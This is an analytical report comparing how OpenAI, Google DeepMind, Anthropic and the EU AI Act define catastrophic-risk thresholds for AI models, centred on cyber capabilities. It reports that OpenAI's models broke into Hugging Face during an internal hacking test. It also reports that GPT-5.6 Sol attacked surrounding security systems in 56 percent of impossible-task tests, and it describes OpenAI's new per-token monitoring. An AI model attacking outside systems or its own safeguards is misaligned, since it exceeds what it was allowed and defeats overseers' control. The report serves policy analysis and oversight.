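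OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The fifth seems most likely, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. Measurement is also a problem. An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. He thought it reasonable to address persuasion through terms of service. Stein-Perlman, who criticised much of the new framework, also thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion, although he remained somewhat worried about models that deceive and manipulate.

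Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. Her objection also applies to the definition of severe harm, since many separate injuries to individuals may never look like one catastrophe. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

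Mowshowitz accepted that society had to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also cited an evaluation of OpenAI's argument by the company's own o3 model, which recommended reinstating persuasion as at least a Research Category. OpenAI had created the Research Categories for dangers that failed its criteria for tracking, so failing those criteria does not explain why persuasion was left out. Because the framework omits persuasion, no degree of persuasive ability can now delay a release under it. OpenAI may still catch a propagandist breaking its usage rules, but only after the model is available.

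### High and Critical

A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat through connected equipment without a person |
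| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

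These descriptions are more concrete than "severe harm", but they leave much open to interpretation. Stein-Perlman points out that a model could meet the biological High threshold by helping 0.01 percent of novices or by helping all of them. He found the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one "extremely high".

OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical in any of the three categories, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met "a Critical standard". It had no such standard in April 2025. The safeguards in the framework's appendix are for High models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

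### Who decides

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, having set in advance the scores that suggest it may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts. It also weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

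The group then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate. Leadership makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. It also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Changes to the framework follow the same route, so unlike changes to Anthropic's policy, they don't need the board's approval. Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants, because he doubts that the advisory group or the board would object successfully.

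OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release and to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do. The advisory group decides unclear cases. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

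In August 2026 there was a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepared this evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company shut down its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, saying that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputed that separate leaders now handled biology and cyber.

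OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in an area where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

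Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, saw the clause as a warning of a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman thought it was a good addition. He did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the competitor, but he thought a public promise to do so was better than none. The conditions prevent OpenAI from silently matching a careless rival, but they also let the least careful developer lower the minimum. OpenAI judges whether the resulting increase in risk is meaningful.

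### The Critical cyber threshold, phrase by phrase

A "tool-augmented" model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if, "without human intervention", it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them. The exploits must cover "all severity levels", and the model must be able to produce them for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.) A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

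The term "tool-augmented" brings more models under the definition. Human hackers rely on software to inspect programs and try out attacks, and a model that is harmless alone may be dangerous with the same software. OpenAI does not specify which tools count. If engineers build a tool that leads a model through each stage of an attack, some of the ability arguably belongs to the tool. OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold in August and September 2026. This probably changed nothing, since the September announcement still described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access".

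The phrase "all severity levels" could exclude a very capable model from the Critical category. Security specialists grade the severity of a flaw partly by how much damage an attacker could do with it. Read strictly, the phrase requires a model to produce exploits at every level, so a model that broke into a company using only moderately serious flaws would not qualify. Neither would a model that was good only at the most destructive exploits, which can't be what OpenAI intended. The phrase is more naturally read as requiring that the model's ability extend to the most severe flaws.

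The next phrase sets several conditions. "Real-world" excludes success on the practice networks and puzzles that cyber evaluations usually use. "Hardened" excludes poorly defended targets, so a model could endanger many small organisations and remain below Critical. "Critical systems" might mean power stations and military networks, or it might include the browsers and operating systems that almost everyone uses. OpenAI gives no list, though it mentions military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure when it describes the harm. It also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so someone could argue that a model with reliable exploits for only two popular operating systems is below Critical, even though those exploits could cause enormous damage.

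The condition "without human intervention" excludes a model that makes an expert hacker vastly more productive but occasionally needs the expert's help. Stein-Perlman made the same objection to the word "automating" in the High threshold, arguing that models might give human hackers a massive boost before being able to replace them. This gap could matter more at Critical. Occasionally having to help the model would matter little to a criminal group with one competent member. In September 2026 OpenAI paraphrased the condition as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet because a person could still guide some steps.

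The second way of reaching the threshold has fewer conditions, with no mention of many systems, critical systems or severity levels. "Novel" is its hardest word to interpret, because most attacks combine known techniques. But OpenAI's description of the associated harm gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations. On that reading, a model that finds an unknown flaw and uses it to complete a single attack on a well-defended target could be Critical.

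### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been taking precautions at the lower level, High, for months. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could be High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first released model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics disputed whether OpenAI had applied all the safeguards its own framework required.

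On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked several outside experts whether the incident met the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it looked "awfully like" it did, and wanted to know whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy suggested that it did, since the models had worked independently over a weekend. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain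 how the threshold worked.

Johnson also identified a possible defence. The exploits might not have covered "all severity levels", and the threshold might require more serious ones, such as those that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI could also have argued that a break-in at one company is weak evidence about "many" critical systems.

These arguments apply only to the first way of reaching the threshold. For the second, OpenAI would have had to argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, that the strategy was not novel, or that the test had given the models more than a general goal. The last argument has some merit, because the test prompted the models to pursue advanced exploits, though not to attack Hugging Face. Calvin and the others therefore had the better reading of this part of the threshold, but its wording did not settle the question.

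OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 28 July it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model. It said it would take the review's results to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. Deactivating the prototype stopped work on that model regardless of its rating. But a rating would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interpreted its threshold, and might have affected work on other models of similar ability.

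### "We cannot rule out" and the partial pause

Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the word Critical to a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI reported that tests and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

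This finding was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still testing it. Under Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4, the same uncertainty would have been enough to treat the model as over the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. It requires extra safeguards for models that have reached or "are forecasted to reach" Critical, but the instruction to halt is part of the entry for Critical itself. Astra therefore got stricter safeguards without a complete halt.

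OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. It told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described this as a requirement of the framework. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview that April, but OpenAI was also restricting its own researchers' use of Astra.

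OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra projects also remained paused, although some training and testing that met the new requirements continued.

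OpenAI also described its new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no such monitoring had been running on the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

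### The designation and its evidence

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, which means the July prototype never received that designation.

The evidence began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for publicly known flaws. Astra scored 100 percent, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

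Those two discoveries and the assessments led by human experts are directly relevant to the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. In the expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. It took over the computer through the browser, and separately went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. Johnson had suggested that "all severity levels" might require this kind of deep access.

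The published evidence strongly supports the words "hardened" and "real-world" in OpenAI's definition. It gives less support for "many", since OpenAI described attacks on one browser, one operating system and one browser component. The evidence also didn't show exploits at every level of severity. OpenAI evidently didn't apply the strictest reading of its definition, which counts in its favour because, under that reading, Astra would have been rated only High. The same flexibility makes it harder to understand why the July prototype wasn't rated Critical, although OpenAI had test results for both models that outsiders could not compare.

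In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and that it could release the model soon. A small group of testers would get access to the most advanced hacking functions first, and access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. In tests designed to get round its refusals, Astra rejected 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still succeeded, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and account monitoring.

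To check for a repeat of what happened in July, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them able to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging for a situation OpenAI had already encountered, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. Stein-Perlman had warned in 2025 that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could behave well in testing and cause harm only rarely afterwards.

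### Whether the promised halt took place

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Some training and evaluation continued throughout August, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the threshold. The run it held back longest, for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI designated the current version as Critical.

Whether this broke the promise depends on dates OpenAI controlled. The instruction to halt applied only once a model had reached Critical, and only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Before September, OpenAI held that Astra might be Critical. When it decided that Astra was Critical, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. It therefore never acknowledged having a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

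That defence is consistent with the text, but it exposes a weakness in the rule. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical once OpenAI "cannot rule out" that it is, so a developer can wait until its safeguards are ready before making the formal determination. The framework also does not require OpenAI to publish the standard it must specify. The September announcement listed the two dangers that safeguards had to cover, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, and gave results for Astra, but it did not set a pass mark that outsiders could apply to the next model.

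A good argument for the partial pause is that researchers need to train and test a model to make it safer, and a complete halt would have stopped that work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment projects into the more secure environments first, which seems a better use of August than leaving Astra untouched. But the company could have written an exception for safety work into the policy in 2025, and because it promised a halt instead, readers had reason to expect one.

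The threshold did make a difference. Because of the finding of 7 August, OpenAI tightened security and monitoring for all work with Astra that used tools, and the designation came with limits on who could use Astra's strongest hacking functions. It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway after the break-in, since it was already strengthening its research systems. The written definition also let Calvin and others ask OpenAI a specific question in July. Nobody could have asked Anthropic the same question about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

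OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but the update did not arrive in time. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September it was still "working on a framework", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November it brought METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire into the company to assess its models and safeguards, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. It also published an overview of its practices, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, may define catastrophic risk differently. By early December the company did not appear to have published a new Preparedness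 Framework, leaving the April 2025 definition of Critical in place.

The September guidelines suggest how the next version might differ. In them, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to justify continuing such a run even if nobody had yet decided whether the model was Critical.

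## Google DeepMind, and one capability measured by three definitions

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, adopted its first safety framework in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Its threshold for hacking depends on how much harm a model would add. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic has no hacking threshold, so the three companies could treat the same model in three different ways.

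### Critical capability levels

In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are "critical capability levels". To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

| Area | What puts a model at the critical level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives attackers with low to medium resources uplift in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
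| Cyber | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research, acceleration | "Has been used" to speed up AI development, so that progress runs substantially faster than in the past |
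| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, and it chooses the reference scenarios. But it gives no figure for "severe", and the glossary it added in 2026 has no entry for the word, so an outsider who tested a Gemini model thoroughly would still not know how much harm Google counts as severe.

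The acceleration level covers only acceleration that has already happened, so a model that could greatly speed up research would not qualify until researchers had used it and progress had sped up. Anthropic avoids this problem by also counting acceleration it expects.

### Early warnings and the people who act on them

Google runs "early warning evaluations", tests built around specific threats, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Staff compare the results with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level, so that a model doesn't cross that level unnoticed before the next assessment. A later version of the same model gets a full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that its risk is acceptable.

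When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff must assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which will usually centre on safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. That could be reasonable if the test was too easy, but it means staff decide case by case how to respond to an alert.

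Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both set off the cyber alert. The excerpt in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes the newer model as better at hacking but short of the uplift that the critical level requires. Google measures that uplift indirectly. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, its risk modelling focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Staff then have to judge how large a reduction would add severe harm.

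Google DeepMind leaves the final decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, points out that Google doesn't identify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders can at least identify who makes the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google can still sell a model at a critical level if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case. For models that reach a misuse level, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. For internal use and further training, it requires only adequate security for the model weights, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a Critical model.

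Google DeepMind decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release the model, it may also consider other companies' models already on the market, because it reasons that a release adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause but, unlike Google, promises to announce when it uses the clause and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

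### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first version, from 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0, from 4 February 2025, also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers', according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The September 2025 version, which METR compared with other companies' policies, no longer had autonomy as a separate category.

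That version, 3.0, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. An extraordinarily persuasive model could therefore cross a threshold at Google without crossing one at OpenAI.

Version 3.0 also changed the biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) preserves the earlier wording, under which a model had to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause "a mass casualty event". Google extended the threshold to attackers with medium resources and replaced "a mass casualty event" with "expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) described its revisions as sharpening the definitions, but the new biological wording includes more attackers and is less concrete about the harm.

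In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It could include a model that helps with a small poison-gas attack, a case Anthropic had excluded from its own threshold two months earlier. The GovAI review notes that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

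The other tracked level concerns models that understand their surroundings and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This level replaced the exploratory critical levels for misalignment in version 3.0. Google now has a process for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but a tracked level, unlike a critical one, doesn't require a safety case. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right and finds its definition "notably vague".

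Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models at the misuse levels, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The reviewer judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because Google would now respond to some dangers before they became severe.

### One hacking ability, three definitions

Anterola and colleagues classify Google's cyber threshold as based on outcomes and OpenAI's as based on capability, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists Google's as a capability threshold. It also lists a capability threshold for Anthropic, quoting the "Cyber Operations" entry but not Anthropic's admission that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Anthropic deleted the entry later that month.

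Anterola and colleagues compare the definitions with their expected-harm formula. It multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the same product calculated without AI.

Suppose a new model can carry out an entire break-in at a reasonably well-defended company, which would make it High under OpenAI's definition. Suppose also that ransomware gangs gain little from it, because they are short of people to negotiate with victims and launder the money. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

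| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | 1,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100 million |
| With the model | 1,100 | 6% | $2 million | $132 million |

The model adds $32 million a year. If Google took "severe" to mean $1 billion a year, the model would be far below its critical level. (Anterola and colleagues borrow $1 billion as a rough reference point from state laws, which apply it to damage from a single incident.)

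If the gangs automate the rest of their business and make 10,000 attempts a year, expected harm rises to $1.2 billion. The model accounts for $1.1 billion of that and crosses Google's threshold, though its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI's rating would be the same in both cases.

Google's definition is closer to what people fear, but applying it requires facts about criminals and their victims that no test of the model can provide. It also takes better defences into account, so a company could argue that automated patching keeps the added harm low however good its model is at breaking into systems. OpenAI's definition leaves out criminals, victims and defences, which makes it cruder but easier for an outsider to check.

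The gap between the two may be smaller for the most capable models. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion in harm a year if it were open to the public. Roughly $49.7 billion of this comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where defenders also use AI heavily, but the calculation doesn't account for that defensive use. Excluding those attacks would still leave about $18 billion, well above the reference point, although the inputs are largely the researchers' own assumptions.

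### What happened in April 2026

Two releases that month show the practical difference a threshold makes. The results below come from runs of the 32-step attack on a practice corporate network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks | Treatment by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | About 11 | 0 of 10 | Treated as High |
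| GPT-5.5 (April) | 22 | 2 of 10 | Treated as High, with safeguards and a trusted-access programme |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 6 of 10 | No cyber threshold; Anthropic chose to restrict access |

Anterola and colleagues see GPT-5.5 as an example of a threshold working as intended, because OpenAI set the criteria in advance and published the results and its response. Mythos Preview performed better but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. It is fair to criticize the policy for this, though Anthropic's voluntary restriction was stricter than a public release with safeguards. These results include no Google model, so they don't show how the same test would relate to Google's threshold.

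Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies, which could still set stricter rules. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a measurable rate, using a fixed token budget and testing setup. The budget matters because models do better with more tokens, and a model that fails every run at 100 million might succeed with more. This rule would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April, but it would not have required OpenAI to act on GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was already treating as High.

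To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, the researchers would trigger the rule only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. However, with the method they name, a single success is enough to meet that condition. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent. A workable version would need a higher minimum rate or a required number of successes.

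### Biology and AI research

To show why they could not put a number on biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, turning it into a weapon, delivering it and evading detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model's advice doubles the chance of planning well but the later stages remain nearly impossible, the overall chance might rise from one in a million to two in a million.

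Existing tests mostly measure planning and the parts of enhancement that depend on knowledge. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps someone make or deliver the weapon, the stages with the greatest potential consequences. The researchers therefore leave the number of attempts and the casualties per attack blank, so for biology the formula mainly shows what still needs to be measured.

For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress rather than expected harm, because faster research could worsen many dangers and has no single route to harm. An assessor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its past trend, and check whether a new model breaks from it. They believe this would cover the wording all three companies already use.

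All three companies refer to the pace of progress, but they set different thresholds. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Google requires progress to be "substantially accelerating" and gives no number. If the pace tripled, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not have met that test, while Google could argue either way.

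By autumn 2026 this difference was no longer hypothetical. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. Research may have sped up more at Anthropic, but without a shared measure, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the companies and how much from their definitions.

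### Twelve policies, and how much they commit to

The variation is wider across the rest of the industry. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. Nine policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only release, while Magic and NVIDIA covered only development. Seven policies addressed how to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. This affects every threshold, because a model may appear to fall below a threshold if testers don't push it hard enough.

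METR's count records whether a policy contains an element, so policies that share an element can still differ greatly. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI both have a cyber level called "Critical". According to the definitions reproduced by the Frontier Model Forum, a model can reach Microsoft's level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. OpenAI's level requires the model to do far more, and without a person's help. A model that turned amateurs into competent hackers could be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI.

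*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the content of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall can't be attributed to the immaturity of the science.

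The criteria build on a model of risk management from a paper led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this assessment. A reader who doubts that AI companies should manage risk as the nuclear industry does will give the totals less weight. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company may act better or worse than its written policy. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so others can check them. The scores predate the 2026 revisions at Anthropic and Google.

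Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Google's cyber threshold fits that description. Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers not already on their lists. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for improving risk management internally than for helping outsiders hold a company to account.

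### Agreement among six companies

The Frontier Model Forum sees more agreement, particularly on biology. In May 2025, it reported an "emerging consensus" around one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do. In February 2026, the Forum reported a similar consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for helping non-experts and one for carrying out attacks alone from start to finish.

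The agreement is useful because it identifies the situations that several leading developers independently chose to worry about, and it gives regulators a place to start. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift, that the right baseline is an open question, and that companies must still use their own judgement. It recommends using the biological threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

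The members' definitions still differed in ways that could change whether a model met them. Amazon's required a model to help a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, whereas Anthropic's required only help with obtaining, producing or deploying one. OpenAI and Anthropic measured uplift against fixed baselines dated two years apart, while Amazon's baseline changed over time. Google and Anthropic have since rewritten the definitions the Forum listed.

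Anterola and colleagues consider the agreement on biology "only textual". As evidence, they cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that, if its threshold was taken "at face value", "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. Anthropic called that a very literal reading that didn't match the risks it had in mind, and changed the wording the following month. If a company doesn't apply its own words literally, similar wording in two companies' policies is weak evidence that they would make the same decision.

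The consensus also comes from a small group. The Forum's tables cover six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Academics and government officials joined the discussions on biology, but the Forum based its cyber report on discussions among member firms. The other six developers in METR's comparison, including xAI and NVIDIA, are not in the tables. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, although Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Any of the companies missing from the tables could release a model that gives a novice the same dangerous help without having agreed to the Forum's definition.

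## The EU AI Act: systemic risk and the list of harms that count

The EU AI Act applies to developers whether or not they have agreed to its definitions. A company based anywhere that supplies a general-purpose model in the European Union must follow the Act's rules for such models, and has extra duties if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

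The Act uses general definitions to pick out the models that need close attention, but it sets no threshold for ability in hacking or biology. Providers define the dangerous levels of ability themselves, usually by following a code of practice.

### Three definitions

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

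Few developers could apply that description with confidence, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model probably counts if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose this threshold after estimating the training compute of eight widely used models, most with between one and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in a public consultation, but raised it after deciding that several of the reference models for that figure came from academic or non-profit research and were not typical of what the Act should cover.

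The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the compute threshold. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

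Under the second definition, high-impact capabilities are ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission confirms that it does not refer to any fixed level of ability. It rises whenever the best models improve, whereas a company threshold such as OpenAI's "High" stays the same until the company rewrites it. A model could therefore drop out of the European category while remaining just as dangerous.

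The third definition is systemic risk, which means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The definition covers a much wider range of harms than any company framework but a narrow range of models, because only a model at or near the frontier can pose systemic risk. A specialised biology model that could do little else would fall outside the definition, even if it gave a novice dangerous help.

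### How a model enters the category

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The company responsible for the model, which the Act calls its provider, must estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits, and explain how it was calculated. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

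Providers can try to rebut the presumption by showing that their model, exceptionally, is not among the most advanced. They carry the burden of proof and must present evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk that the provider has to keep managing. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

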